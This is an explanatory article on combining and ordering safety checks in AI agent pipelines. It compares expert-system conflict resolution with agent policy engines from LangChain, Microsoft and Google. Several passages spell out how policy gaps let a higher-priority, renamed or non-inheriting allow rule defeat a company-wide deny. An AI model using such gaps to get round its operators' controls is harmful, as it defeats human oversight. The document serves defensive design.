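# Ordering Safety Checks in AI Agent Pipelines and Resolving Conflicts Between Them

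## Safety checks in an agent pipeline and what it means for them to conflict

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record, editing a file or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. Some of those actions do damage when the model chooses badly, so developers add safety checks that run before the software acts. A check is any component that judges an agent's input, output or proposed action for safety or policy. Vendors also call it a guardrail, guard, rail or gate. It may be a few lines of code that search for card numbers, a written company rule, a second language model acting as judge, or an employee who clicks "approve".

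An agent in a working business tends to collect several safety checks, often added by people who didn't coordinate with each other. For example, the security team might add a filter, and a year later the billing team might add an exception. When two checks give different answers about the same action, the software needs a combining rule to turn those answers into one decision. Designers have based combining rules on each check's priority number, how specific or recent it is, its position in a list, and how strict its answer is. The order in which checks run also matters, because one check can alter an action before the next receives it, or stop the chain.

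The problem is much older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers who built expert systems, programs that reason with if-then rules, had to choose between competing rules, and they called this choice "conflict resolution".

### The agent loop and its hooks

An agent runs in a loop. The software sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool, with the tool's name and arguments. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool, or when another component stops it.

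A hook is a point in this loop where outside code may run. *Custom middleware*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source agent framework LangChain, describes four hooks at fixed points: before the agent starts, before each model call, after each model response, and after the agent finishes. Two more hooks are wrappers, one around each model call and one around each tool call. A wrapper receives the request and a function that passes it onward. The developer decides whether the wrapper calls that function once, several times (to retry after an error) or not at all, in which case the tool never runs. BoxLang, a programming language with its own agent library, has a tool-call wrapper and also separate hooks before and after each tool call.

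The choice of hook limits what a check can prevent. A check before the model call can catch a hostile instruction in a customer's message or in a web page that a tool fetched on the previous turn. A check after the model call receives the proposed action before the agent carries it out. A check after a tool call is too late to stop an action such as sending an email, but it can keep a leaked record out of the model's next prompt. Some systems also intervene earlier. The guardrail layer in *MAS-Guard* (2026), a design for both single agents and teams of agents, also intercepts tool registrations, which make new tools available to the agent.

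Developers usually package checks as middleware, components that wrap the agent's model and tool calls and can inspect, change or stop them. When an agent has several, the developer supplies them as a list, and LangChain runs the list as follows:

1. Before-hooks run in list order.
2. After-hooks run in reverse order.
3. Wrappers nest, with the first-listed one outside all the others, so the first-listed check receives the input first and the output last.

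BoxLang follows the same convention, in which input passes through the outer layer first and output passes through it last.

LangChain's page advises placing critical middleware first in the list. This is sensible for a filter on user input, because it runs before any other component has touched the text. Under this convention, however, a filter on the model's output runs last if it is placed first. It then has the advantage of checking the final wording, but every other layer has already worked on unfiltered text.

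A proposed tool call is part of the model's response, so checks on the after-model hook receive it in reverse list order, but checks written as tool-call wrappers receive it in list order. A developer who moves a set of checks from one hook to the other therefore reverses the order in which they run, even if the list itself doesn't change.

### What a check can return

The simplest scheme has two verdicts, allow and refuse. *VEPA* (2026), a paper on guardrails whose rules change over an agent's lifetime, defines a guardrail as a layer that evaluates events and allows or refuses each one. An event is an agent action together with its context: who is acting, who receives the result, what data is involved, what authorization exists, and which tool is in use. A small language model converts the raw text into a structured record of the event, and *VEPA*'s rules operate on that record. Even a rule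 with precise logic can therefore produce the wrong verdict if the model misreads the event, for example by recording the wrong recipient.

Real products need more than two verdicts. A check may return any of five:

- allow
- ask a person
- deny
- rewrite, meaning the action may proceed in an altered form
- no opinion, because the check doesn't apply to this event

Rewriting is common enough that frameworks build it in. A tool-call wrapper in LangChain can change a call's parameters before the tool runs, and BoxLang's middleware can change, reject, defer or suspend a call.

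"Allow" and "no opinion" both let a run continue when no other check blocks it, but they differ when another check returns "deny". A combining rule might weigh an allow against the deny, while "no opinion" gives it nothing to weigh. LangChain's before- and after-hooks don't distinguish the two. A hook that returns nothing lets the run continue, and no return value means "proceed even if another layer blocks this". A permission written as its own middleware layer therefore has the same effect as "no opinion".

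A check may crash or time out without returning a verdict. The system then either blocks the action (fails closed) or lets it through (fails open). LangChain's page tells developers not to let middleware errors crash the agent. That advice is reasonable for a logging component but incomplete for a safety check, because the developer who catches the error still has to choose whether to block the action or let it through.

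### A running example

Suppose a customer asks a company's support agent for last month's statement. The agent finds the statement, which contains the customer's account number, and proposes a tool call to email it to the address on file. Four checks apply.

| Check | What it is | When it applies | Verdict on the original email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | company-wide written rule | any message containing an account number | deny |
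| Rule B | billing team's written rule | a statement going to the customer's own verified address | allow |
| Check C | filter | any message containing an account number | rewrite: mask the number |
| Check D | human approval | any email to an outside address | ask a person |

None of the four is a mistake. Rule A guards against leaks, and whoever wrote it probably wasn't thinking about customers who want their own statements. Rule B exists because those customers have a right to their statements. Deleting either rule would remove the conflict but bring back the problem the deleted rule was meant to solve.

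The customer might receive the full statement, a masked statement, either of these after an employee has approved it, or nothing. The outcome depends on how the system combines the verdicts and the order in which the checks run.

### When verdicts conflict

*VEPA* formally defines conflict for the two-verdict case. Let E be the set of all possible events. Two rules r and r′ conflict if, on some event e* in E, both fire and one asserts "allow" while the other asserts "refuse". The triple (r, r′, e*) is a witness to the conflict. A policy is conflict-free if no two of its rules conflict.

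By this definition Rules A and B conflict, as the statement email shows. They conflicted before any customer wrote in, because the definition only requires that such an event be possible. In almost all other cases, they do not conflict. If the same statement were going to an unverified address, Rule A would deny it and Rule B would not apply. If the message were a reply about opening hours, neither rule would apply.

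Two checks or rules conflict on an event when both apply to it and their verdicts cannot both be followed. This definition is broader than "opposite verdicts", which is too narrow when there are five possible verdicts. Rule A and Check D conflict because A would block the email outright, while D would let it go if an employee agreed, though nobody will notice the conflict until an employee says yes. Check C and Check D don't conflict, because the system can mask the number and then ask an employee.

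Rule B and Check D are a harder case, because whether they conflict depends on what the billing team meant by "allow". If the team meant that billing has no objection, D can still request approval and both verdicts stand. If they meant that such an email may be sent immediately, a request for approval defeats the purpose of the rule. Written policies seldom specify which meaning is intended, and any rule for combining the verdicts will implicitly apply one or the other.

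Two checks that overlap do not conflict if they agree, as when Rule A denies the email and a model judge trained on privacy cases denies it too. No combining rule is needed, although the person reading the log may want to know both reasons.

A check is redundant if removing it would never change a decision, because some other check always gives the same verdict wherever it applies. A billing-team rule that denied account numbers in marketing emails would be redundant beside Rule A if both rules recognized account numbers perfectly. But if Rule A's pattern misses numbers with spaces between the digits and the billing rule's pattern doesn't, the billing rule isn't redundant, because it catches marketing emails that Rule A misses.

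Checks can interfere with each other even when they don't disagree. One check interferes with another when it changes or blocks what the other receives. A post about AI middleware from TanStack, a family of open-source web libraries, provides an example. The middleware can process the model's answer piece by piece as it streams out, for example to redact personal data, and it can drop a piece entirely, so that later middleware never receives it. TanStack presents this as a convenience, and it is one for formatting code. But a later component that counts attempted leaks would count too few, and its output wouldn't show the error.

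Checks A and C in the running example have this relation. Check A applies only to messages that contain an account number, and Check C removes account numbers, so A has nothing to judge if C runs first. Asking whether "deny" and "rewrite" conflict in the abstract is of little use, because the two checks may never judge the same text.

LangChain's documentation also uses the word "conflict", but for cases where two wrappers around a model call write different values to the same field of the agent's stored state. Under its rule, the outer layer's value replaces the inner layer's because the framework applies it second. This rule governs stored data rather than verdicts, though it can affect them. If an inner check records a response as high risk and an outer one writes "low" to the same field, any later check that reads the field gets "low".

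### Match, choose, act

Expert-system researchers faced a simpler version of this problem in production systems. A production system is a program made entirely of if-then rules, called productions, which operate on a store of facts called working memory. *OPS5 User's Manual* (Forgy, 1981) describes the cycle that runs such a program. In the match step, the interpreter finds every rule whose conditions the current facts satisfy. In the conflict-resolution step, it selects one of those rules, or halts if there are none. In the act step, it carries out the rule's actions, which usually change the facts, and then returns to the match step. *Control Requirements for the Design of Production System Architectures* (Rychener, 1977) lists the procedure for resolving conflicts as one of the four parts that define a production system, along with working memory, the store of rules and the cycle itself.

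The conflict set contains every pairing of a rule with the particular facts that satisfy it at a given moment. One of Forgy's sample rules matches when there is an active goal to find a block of some colour and there is a block of that colour. It records a pointer to the block and marks the goal satisfied. Suppose the goal is to find a red block and working memory contains two. The rule matches once for each block, so the conflict set has two members. The interpreter picks one and fires it. The goal is then no longer active, so the other pairing no longer matches and leaves the set.

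If the rule did not mark the goal satisfied, its conditions would still be true after it fired, and an interpreter with no memory of what it had done could fire it on the same block forever. Refraction prevents this. Rychener and Newell (1977) state in *An Instructable Production System* that a rule does not fire twice on the same facts unless some part of those facts has re-entered working memory since. They note that this stops most infinite loops and other useless repetition.

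Their system, an early member of the OPS language family that includes OPS5, applied refraction first and then a series of tie-breakers. It selected the rule that matched the newest facts. If rules were still tied, it selected the one with more conditions, then the most recently created one, and finally picked arbitrarily. They report that the system rarely needed anything beyond refraction and the newest-facts test. They called the whole list experimental and expected to revise it.

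John McDermott and Charles Forgy, who had helped design the first OPS language at Carnegie Mellon University, examined what makes one such list better than another in a 1976 report, "Production System Conflict Resolution Strategies", which became a chapter of the book *Pattern-Directed Inference Systems*. Their criteria were sensitivity and stability, which are among the topics Yaakov (2007) picks out in *rulebase conflict resolution*, a short blog post on the chapter. Sensitivity is responsiveness to the demands of the environment, and stability is continuity of behaviour. The two conflict because a system that drops its current task whenever a new fact arrives will finish very little, while one that never does so will miss important facts. Rychener and Newell appeal to both criteria in justifying their preference for the newest facts, which directs the system toward recent events and also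 lets current goals reach completion.

### Where the analogy fails

Part of this carries over fairly well to agents. *MAS-Guard* organizes its checks as task-specific "experts", each of which declares the types of event and the conditions under which it applies. For each event, the system selects the set of eligible experts. This is the match step, and the set it produces closely resembles the conflict set. *MAS-Guard* does this to avoid unnecessary model calls on irrelevant events and trusted cases. It does save calls, but an eligibility condition can also settle a conflict without anyone having decided it. If Check D exempted verified customers as a trusted case, it would no longer disagree with Rule B, and the employee would lose the chance to look at the email.

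The choose step does not carry over well to safety checks. A production system picks which rule fires next, and a rule that loses stays in the conflict set and may fire on a later cycle if its facts still hold. A set of checks has to produce one decision from many verdicts, about an action that may be impossible to reverse. If the system follows Rule B and sends the email, a later deny from Rule A cannot prevent it.

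Refraction works for safety checks only if each proposed action counts as new facts, even when its wording is identical to an earlier one, because a check has to answer every proposal. Suppose Rule A denies the email and the agent proposes the identical email again, as an agent may after a failure. If the second proposal enters working memory afresh, refraction as Rychener and Newell state it lets Rule A fire again and block the email. But if the software recognizes the email as one it already holds and doesn't re-enter it, Rule A doesn't fire, because it has already fired on those facts.

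McDermott and Forgy's criteria also need adjusting. Sensitivity still matters, because the decision ought to change if the customer's address loses its verified status a minute before the email goes out. Stability matters too, but here it means that the same event should get the same decision tomorrow. Neither criterion measures whether the winning rule was the safe one to follow. Checks nearly always have a safe side to prefer, unlike the rules about finding blocks.

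Some production systems apply every rule that matches instead of choosing one. Middlesex University's *Conflict Resolution Strategy*, a page of course notes, gives the Parsimonious Production System as an example. Covrigaru and Kieras (1987), who described its implementation, complained that features such as conflict resolution create obscure interactions between rules and make most production systems hard to program. Applying every matching rule removes that source of obscurity and seems closer to what a set of checks needs, since every verdict is considered. But it works only if the resulting actions can all happen together, and those of rules A and B can't, because one requires the email to stay and the other requires it to go.

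## Resolving conflicts by priority number

The most direct way to resolve a conflict between two rules is to give every rule a number in advance and follow the one with the higher number. Expert-system programmers call this number salience, while the usual term in agent products is priority. Microsoft and Google both use this method by default in their agent policy engines. Programmers knew its faults long before either company adopted it.

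### Salience in CLIPS

CLIPS is a language for writing production systems, which NASA first built in the 1980s. A CLIPS program keeps its conflict set as an ordered list, called the agenda, and always fires the rule at the top. According to CLIPS's *Defrule Construct*, a chapter of the language's manual, salience is an integer from −10,000 to +10,000, and a rule gets 0 if its author declares nothing. When a rule newly matches, CLIPS finds its place on the agenda as follows:

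1. The rule goes above every rule of lower salience and below every rule of higher salience.
2. Among rules of equal salience, a secondary strategy decides. The programmer can choose from seven. The default, called depth, puts the newest match on top.
3. If the strategy can't separate two rules, their order is arbitrary, and programmers shouldn't rely on it.

Salience therefore takes precedence over every other criterion. Recency and specificity, which decided most conflicts in the OPS languages, matter only among rules with the same salience.

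The manual recommends salience over the secondary strategies because a declared number makes the intended order explicit. A strategy such as depth orders rules by when facts happened to arrive, so a later reader can't tell whether the original programmer wanted that order. The manual also sets a convention that if two rules have the same salience and can match at the same time, their order should not matter. In its example of a violation, one rule needs fact *a* and adds fact *b*, while another needs facts *a* and *d*, deletes *a* and adds *c*. If the first rule fires first, the program ends up with both *b* and *c*. If the second fires first, *a* is gone and *b* is never added. One of the seven strategies randomly orders rules of equal salience so that programmers can test for this kind of mistake.

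The same chapter warns against overusing salience values, because dozens of them are as hard to understand as an implicit strategy. A well-designed program rarely needs more than five values if it is simple, or ten if it is complex. The chapter suggests defining them as named variables in one place, such as a "high priority" of 100 and a "low priority" of −100.

In CLIPS, a rule that loses on salience, its priority number, can still fire later, so a badly chosen number often just delays the rule. Priority numbers have a greater effect in most agent products. In Microsoft's and Google's engines, the matching rule with the highest number decides and the engine ignores the rest, so a badly chosen number can prevent a safety rule from taking effect.

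### How priority numbers go wrong

A rule's priority number matters only in relation to the numbers on other rules. Suppose Rule A, which denies any message containing an account number, has priority 200. The billing team wants an exception for customers' own statements, so it writes Rule B and gives it priority 300. B then overrides A, as the team intended, but it also overrides every other rule below 300, including rules the team has never read. If the fraud team has a rule at 250 that blocks all email about accounts a thief may have taken over, B overrides that rule too, and the agent will send a statement to an address that the thief may have verified.

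Giving each of n rules a distinct priority number determines which rule takes precedence in all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Twelve rules make 66 pairs, and whoever wrote the rules probably had an opinion about only a handful of those pairs.

Priority numbers also tend to rise, because raising a rule's number is the easiest way to make it win, and the person who raises it rarely has to deal with the consequences. When the fraud team discovers that its block no longer works, it can move the block to 400, and the next billing exception will start at 500. Both teams are behaving reasonably, but neither has told the other which rule should win or why.

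The third fault is that priority numbers hide the program's control flow. An engine that reads rules from the highest number down and stops at the first match is running an ordinary if/else-if chain. A programmer can read such a chain from top to bottom when it is all in one place, but rules with priority numbers may be in any order and in several files, so the reader has to sort them first. CLIPS's *User's Guide* makes the related point that programmers who arrange their rules so that only one can ever be active have written a sequential program and should have used a sequential language.

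### The maintenance evidence from XCON

The classic case of a rule base that became hard to maintain is XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure computer systems. John McDermott, who co-wrote the 1976 report on conflict resolution, built the first version under the name R1. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of the rules changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and started writing XCON's successor in it. Soloway and colleagues assessed the successor's potential while DEC was still writing it, so their paper can't establish how maintenance went afterwards.

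DEC wrote XCON in OPS5, which orders rules by recency and specificity and has no salience numbers, so XCON's problems are not evidence against priority numbers. Much of the difficulty that Soloway and colleagues describe comes from the size and turnover of the rule set, which would cause problems for any method of combining rules. A set of 6,200 rules has about 19 million pairs, too many to review by hand however conflicts are resolved.

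The part of XCON's history that concerns ordering slightly favours explicit numbers. RIME's name is short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit", which suggests that its designers blamed implicit structure for some of the trouble. This fits the CLIPS manual's criticism of undeclared orderings. But XCON's history doesn't show whether numbers are the best way to declare an order.

### The case for priority numbers

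Despite these faults, priority numbers have two advantages for safety checks. The first is that they can make decisions deterministic. If every rule has a different number, the same event under the same rules always gets the same decision, regardless of which check finished first or how a language model assessed the case. Ties weaken this guarantee, and they are common because rules without a declared number usually share the default of 0.

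The other advantage of a priority number is that it records which rule is supposed to win. If Rule B has 300 and Rule A has 200, a reviewer who thinks A should win can object before the change goes live. The number also lets an organization make an exception such as Rule B, which would have no effect if a deny always won.

The organization can keep both advantages if it uses a few named levels instead of freely chosen numbers, as the CLIPS manual recommends. It might have one level for legal and fraud blocks, a lower one for approved exceptions and a third for general rules. The billing team would then have to argue about which level its rule belongs to, which is more useful than arguing about whether 300 is high enough. The organization would still need a rule for ties within a level, and for safety checks the obvious choice is to apply the stricter verdict.

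### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Governance Toolkit in April as open-source software that works with existing agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Teams can adopt its policy engine on its own. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft of the version 1.0 specification, gives each rule a name, a condition, an action and an integer priority, which defaults to 0. The action can be allow, deny, block (another word for deny) or audit, which permits the agent's action and logs it. When several policies produce competing decisions, the toolkit offers four strategies:

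- *Priority first match*: the highest number wins.
- *Deny overrides*: one deny defeats any number of allows.
- *Allow overrides*: one allow defeats any number of denies.
- *Most specific wins*: the narrower scope wins.

By default, the toolkit uses priority first match, in which the matching rule with the highest priority number wins, whether it allows or denies the action. Microsoft's Rust edition includes a test that an allow at priority 10 beats a deny at priority 1. Yet Microsoft's *Policy Engine* tutorial calls deny overrides "the safest choice for most enterprise deployments". Microsoft's stated reason for the default is backward compatibility, which matters to existing users but gives a team writing its first policy no reason to accept it.

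A developer sets the strategy in code, not in the policy file, so one file can produce different decisions in two applications. The CLIPS *User's Guide* warns that borrowed expert systems may similarly run incorrectly under someone else's settings, and it recommends writing the settings into the program.

One of the tutorial's sample policies shows how priority numbers can make control flow hard to see. Microsoft presents it as a strict policy for production, with six rules and a default of deny. Five rules, with priorities from 100 down to 90, deny actions that exceed token or tool-call limits, execute code, access the shell, or have low confidence. The sixth, at priority 50, audits every call to a named tool. Because audit permits the action and the first matching rule decides, any call to a named tool that gets past the five deny rules is allowed, and the default of deny never applies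 to it. If a developer then adds a rule to deny `delete_resource` but forgets to set its priority, the rule gets priority 0, the audit rule matches first, and the agent can delete resources.

In version 3.2.2 of the Rust edition, a comment on the priority field says that the engine checks rules with higher values first, but the function that evaluates actions checks rules in file order and ignores the field. If an allow rule with priority 1 comes before a deny rule with priority 1,000 and both match, the function therefore allows the action. A separate function does compare priorities, but only among decisions that the developer has collected and passed to it.

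### When a subfolder contradicts its parent

The toolkit also lets an organization put a policy file in a root folder while teams put their own in subfolders. The engine merges these files into one list before it evaluates an action. Can a team then cancel a company-wide deny rule by writing an allow rule with a higher priority number?

Microsoft decided that a team's rule can't override a company-wide deny, even with a higher priority. *Parent deny rules are immutable in policy merge* (2026), a design decision numbered ADR 0014, explains that a team could otherwise defeat central security control by giving its own rule the same name as a company-wide deny, marking it as an override and assigning it a higher priority. Under the decision, the merge drops the team's rule and logs a warning. A team with a legitimate need for an exception has to ask whoever controls the parent file to change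 it. Microsoft accepts this loss of flexibility in exchange for boundaries that "no subdirectory policy can weaken".

The draft specification stops a higher-priority subfolder rule from overriding a root denial only if the two rules have the same name. In its worked example, a root rule called `no-delete` denies deletion at priority 200, and a subfolder rule with the same name allows it at 300. Under sections 11.1 and 11.2, the merge drops the subfolder rule, as intended. But if the team calls the subfolder rule `dev-cleanup` instead, section 11.1 keeps it as a new rule and sorts it above the root rule. Under section 7.1, the first matching rule decides, so the agent is allowed to delete.

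| What the team puts in its subfolder | Result of the merge | Decision on a deletion under first match |
|---|---|---|
| Allow at 300, named `no-delete`, marked as an override | Root deny stays, team's rule goes | Deny |
| Allow at 300, named `dev-cleanup` | Both rules stay | Allow |
| Allow at 100, named `dev-cleanup` | Both rules stay | Deny |
| A file with `inherit: false` | Root file drops out | Depends only on the team's file |

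The gap in the last row is wider than the one left by the renamed rule. A team that sets `inherit: false` removes every policy above its own folder, including deny policies, even without a high priority number.

Section 18.1 of the same draft contradicts the second row. It requires deny rules from different sources to accumulate, so that a deny from any source blocks the action. An engine can't satisfy both this and section 7.1, because the root's deny comes after the matching allow and section 7.1 forbids evaluating it. Microsoft marks section 18.1 as a requirement for every implementation and doesn't limit it to the deny-overrides strategy. However, the draft's checklist for minimum conformance omits section 18.1, while including first-match evaluation and the protection of parent denies. A developer who builds to the checklist will therefore probably produce an engine that allows the deletion.

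Later versions don't clearly settle the matter. Microsoft's .NET package still lists the same four strategies at version 4.0.0. For version 5.0, available as an alpha through Microsoft's *agt-policies* package, the company is replacing the policy layer with the Agent Control Specification. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* explains that the new engine evaluates one policy at each of eight points in the agent's loop. Whoever writes that policy decides how its rules combine, so the engine no longer has to choose between competing priorities. But the toolkit still finds and merges the folder files before the engine receives them, following a separate document on resolution. That merge, rather than the engine, determines whether a renamed allow can defeat a parent's deny.

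### The Unified Policy Architecture

A similar contradiction appears in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a central policy engine for companies that run many agents. The engine collects every statement that matches an action, instead of stopping at the first, and returns "allow", "deny" or "approve", where "approve" means that a person must agree. In the formal model, the statement with the highest priority wins a conflict. If priorities are equal, deny beats approve and approve beats allow. Specificity and then version settle any remaining ties.

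Under this order, an allow at 300 beats a deny at 200. But when Raghav and colleagues describe their policy language, they leave out priority, and any matching deny defeats any allow. The two accounts agree only if all statements have equal priority. This may be what they intend, since the statement format in their policy language has no priority field, but then the first step of their formal model has no effect. If a company adds the field, the two accounts give opposite results whenever an allow has higher priority than every matching deny.

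The last two steps, which compare specificity and version, can't change the decision. By then the engine has compared priorities and verdicts, so all the remaining statements have the same verdict.

Still, the formal model handles ties better than the Microsoft draft, which doesn't specify an order for rules with equal priority. In the formal model, deny wins a tie. People can still make exceptions by giving an allow rule a higher number, and if someone forgets to set a number, the mistake tends to block an action rather than allow it.

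### Gemini CLI's tiers

Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, limits escalation by controlling who may use which numbers. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, the official documentation, sorts rules into five tiers according to where they come from: default (1), extension (2), workspace (3), user (4) and administrator (5). Rules in the workspace tier currently have no effect. Within a tier, an author gives each rule a priority from 0 to 999, and the software computes

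final priority = tier + (priority / 1000)

When rules conflict, the one with the highest final priority applies. A user's rule can reach at most 4.999, and an administrator's lowest is 5.000, so no user can override an administrator. This handles the case that Microsoft's merge rules miss, because it depends on a rule's source, not its name. The same arrangement limits Gemini CLI's "yolo" mode, in which a built-in rule allows every tool. That rule belongs to the default tier and can't exceed 1.999, so a user's deny rule still overrides it.

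The tiers let an administrator's rule override a user's even when the user's rule is safer. An administrator's allow at 5.000 overrides a user's deny at 4.999, so users can't be more cautious than their company if the company has explicitly allowed a command. Within a tier, an allow can still override a deny if its number is higher, so an administrator's allow at 5.020 overrides another administrator's deny at 5.010. The scheme also relies on file permissions. On Linux and macOS, the software ignores policies in the standard administrator folder unless the root account owns the folder and no other account can write to it. This stops an ordinary user from posing as an administrator, but a mistake in the permissions also removes the company's denies.

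Google has numbered the tiers in Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* inconsistently. An earlier edition had three tiers, with administrators at 3. The current edition assigns 3 to workspaces, but its worked examples still put workspace rules at 2, users at 3 and administrators at 4. The ranking among these groups hasn't changed, so the error doesn't affect the software, but it could easily mislead someone who compares an old log with a new policy.

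### The statement email under priority numbers

In the running example, four checks match the agent's proposal to email a customer's statement. If all four are rules in one engine where the highest number wins, only the top rule affects the result, whichever of the 24 possible orders they are in.

| Rule with the highest number | What happens to the email |
|---|---|
| A (deny account numbers) | The system blocks it |
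| B (allow customers' own statements) | The customer gets the full statement |
| C (mask the number) | The customer gets a masked statement, and nobody reviews it |
| D (ask a person) | The customer gets the full statement if an employee agrees |

A cautious company might well want both C and D, so that the customer gets a masked statement that an employee has approved. No numbering produces this result, because an engine that applies only the winning rule has to discard one of them. Priority numbers suit the conflict between A and B, where only one rule can apply, but they are a poor fit for checks that could all be applied.

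The products would treat A and B differently depending on who wrote each rule. In Microsoft's draft, if Rule A sits in the root folder at 200 and the billing team's subfolder has Rule B at 300 under a different name, first match sends the full statement, but section 18.1 blocks it. Under Gemini CLI's scheme, if an administrator wrote A and a user wrote B, the system blocks the email whatever number billing chooses, and the customer gets the statement only if an administrator writes the exception.

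The Unified Policy Architecture comes closest to combining C and D because it treats masking as an obligation (a task attached to a decision) and collects obligations from every matching policy statement. If D has the highest priority, the decision is to ask an employee, and C's masking remains as a task. Raghav and colleagues specify that such tasks run before an allowed action continues, but they don't say whether the tasks also run after a person approves an action. If they do, the employee's approval releases a masked statement. The approval also overrides Rule A, because D outranks it, so whoever assigns the priority numbers has to decide whether an employee should have that power.

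## Letting the more specific rule win

An engine can rank rules by how specific they are, so nobody has to give each one a priority number. If one rule covers all messages and another covers only statements to verified customers, the engine can follow the narrower one. People read notices the same way. A shopper who sees "closed on Sundays" above "open Sunday 20 December" knows that the shop will open on the 20th without being told which line takes precedence.

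Software needs an exact definition of "narrower", and designers have used at least three. Which of two rules wins can depend on the definition.

### Three meanings of specificity

The simplest measure of a rule's specificity is the number of conditions it has. OPS5 used this measure only to break ties between rules that matched equally new facts (Brachman and Levesque, 2005, *Rules in Production Systems*, lecture slides).

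CLIPS uses a finer count. According to its *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, a rule gets one point for each comparison with a constant or with a variable that already has a value, and one for each function call in a test. "And", "or", "not" and calls nested inside other calls add nothing. The manual's sample rule scores 5, and one of those points comes from a redundant test. That test checks that a value is a number, but the rule also requires the value to be below 100 and above another quantity, which only a number could be. Programmers can choose the "complexity" strategy, which puts higher-scoring rules first among rules of equal salience, or the "simplicity" strategy, which puts them last.

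Logical inclusion compares the events that rules cover instead of their wording. Rule R is more specific than rule S if every event that matches R also matches S, and at least one event matches S but not R. *A principled approach to reasoning about the specificity of rules* (1990) criticized most existing systems for approximating specificity with measures such as the number of clauses. It proposed computing inclusion using a knowledge base that defines the terms in the rules. For example, if the knowledge base defines a penguin as a kind of bird, software can work out that a one-clause rule about penguins is more specific than a one-clause rule about birds, whereas counting clauses would rank the two rules as equally specific.

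In agent products, "specific" often refers to a rule's organizational scope, not its conditions. A rule for one agent is more specific than a rule for a team's agents, which is more specific than a company-wide rule.

Two pairs of rules show how much these measures can differ. Assume that every email in the company's system has a recipient and a subject line, and that "is an email" counts as a condition.

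| Deny rule | Allow rule | Winner by count | Winner by inclusion | Winner by scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide: emails to unverified addresses (2 conditions) | Company-wide: emails with a recipient and a subject line (3 conditions) | Allow | Deny | Tie |
| Company-wide: emails to unverified addresses (2 conditions) | Support agent only: all emails (1 condition) | Deny | No answer | Allow |

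In the first pair, two redundant conditions raise the allow rule's count to three, but it still covers every email, so the deny rule is narrower. If the rule with more conditions wins, a rule's author can add conditions like these to make it win without narrowing what it covers. In the second pair, the deny rule also covers other agents, while the allow rule also covers verified addresses. Neither set of events contains the other, so inclusion can't rank the rules.

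### The penguin and the Nixon diamond

In Brachman and Levesque's version of the textbook example of specificity, one rule is that a bird can fly, and another is that a bird that is a penguin can't. Both rules match a penguin, but the penguin rule is more specific, so the system concludes that the penguin can't fly. It still concludes that a sparrow can.

Letting the more specific rule win keeps the general rule short. Each exception is a separate rule, so whoever writes the bird rule needn't know about it. Otherwise, they would have to write "birds that are not penguins" and then reopen the rule for ostriches, kiwis and every later exception. Brachman and Levesque's slides also have a rule that birds weighing over 100 can't fly. Some heavy birds aren't penguins and some penguins aren't heavy, so neither exception is narrower than the other, but this does no harm because both lead to the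 same conclusion.

The Nixon diamond is a standard puzzle in the logic of default rules. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically aren't, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Many Quakers aren't Republicans and many Republicans aren't Quakers, so neither rule is an exception to the other, and specificity gives no reason to prefer either conclusion.

Safety rules often overlap without either being narrower, because different teams classify events by different features. A support team may allow emails to verified customers, while a legal team denies emails about disputed accounts. When a verified customer disputes a charge, both rules apply. An engine that ranks rules by inclusion therefore needs a fallback, which for safety checks should be to deny.

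### The argument for following the exception

Even when one rule is clearly narrower, the engine needs a reason to follow it. The usual argument has three premises:

1. People write exceptions after the general rule, so they have taken it into account.
2. They know the particular case better than the author of the general rule did.
3. They mean the exception to override the general rule.

If all three assumptions are true, following the exception carries out the organization's latest and best-informed decision. They are plausible for penguins, but much less so when the general rule denies an action for safety and the exception allows it.

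Safety deny rules are often written after the permissions they conflict with. Suppose the billing team allowed emailed statements in January, the company leaked customer data in March, and the security team then banned account numbers in all messages. The billing team couldn't have considered the ban when it wrote its permission. The security team may have meant to end every existing permission, but if the more specific rule wins, the billing permission survives and nothing alerts the security team.

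The premise about knowledge is partly true. The billing team knows that customers need their statements, and it probably understands the harm in blocking them better than the security team does. But it may know nothing about how thieves take over accounts. Whoever writes an allow rule usually knows why the action is useful, but a safety deny rule may depend on facts about attackers that only another team has. A local deny rule is different, because a team that forbids its own agent an action has usually noticed a danger or decided that the agent doesn't need it.

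A narrow rule doesn't show which other rules its author meant it to override. The billing team, for example, may have meant its rule to override the rule against account numbers but not a fraud block.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. If the engine wrongly applies a narrow deny, a customer or employee will probably complain, and someone can fix the rule. But when it wrongly applies a narrow allow, the email is sent and perhaps nobody notices. It is therefore reasonable to let a local deny limit a general allow because it is more specific, but a local allow needs better evidence than its narrowness before it overrides a safety deny.

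### "Most specific wins" in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit resolves conflicts by priority number by default, but it also offers a "most specific wins" option, under which the rule with the narrowest scope wins. Priority numbers then matter only between rules with the same scope. The draft specification ranks four scopes from broadest to narrowest: global (0), tenant (1), organization (2) and agent (3). *Chapter 4*, a Microsoft tutorial on conditional policies, compares the first three to rules from a chief executive, a division head and a department manager, and the fourth to a rule for one particular agent.

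In a code example from Microsoft, an agent-level allow at priority 50 overrides a global deny at priority 100. This happens because the strategy's sorting function, as written in the toolkit's Rust edition, compares scopes and then priorities. It doesn't compare the rules' verdicts or conditions, so an agent-level rule that allows everything overrides a global rule that denies one dangerous command. The same function also lets an agent-level deny at priority 1 override a global allow at priority 100, which is the safer direction.

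The labels are also easy to misapply. The draft describes "tenant" as covering a tenant or a team, and "organization" as covering an organizational unit. If a team lead labels a rule "tenant", it will lose to a department's rule labelled "organization", even though most people would call the team's rule more specific.

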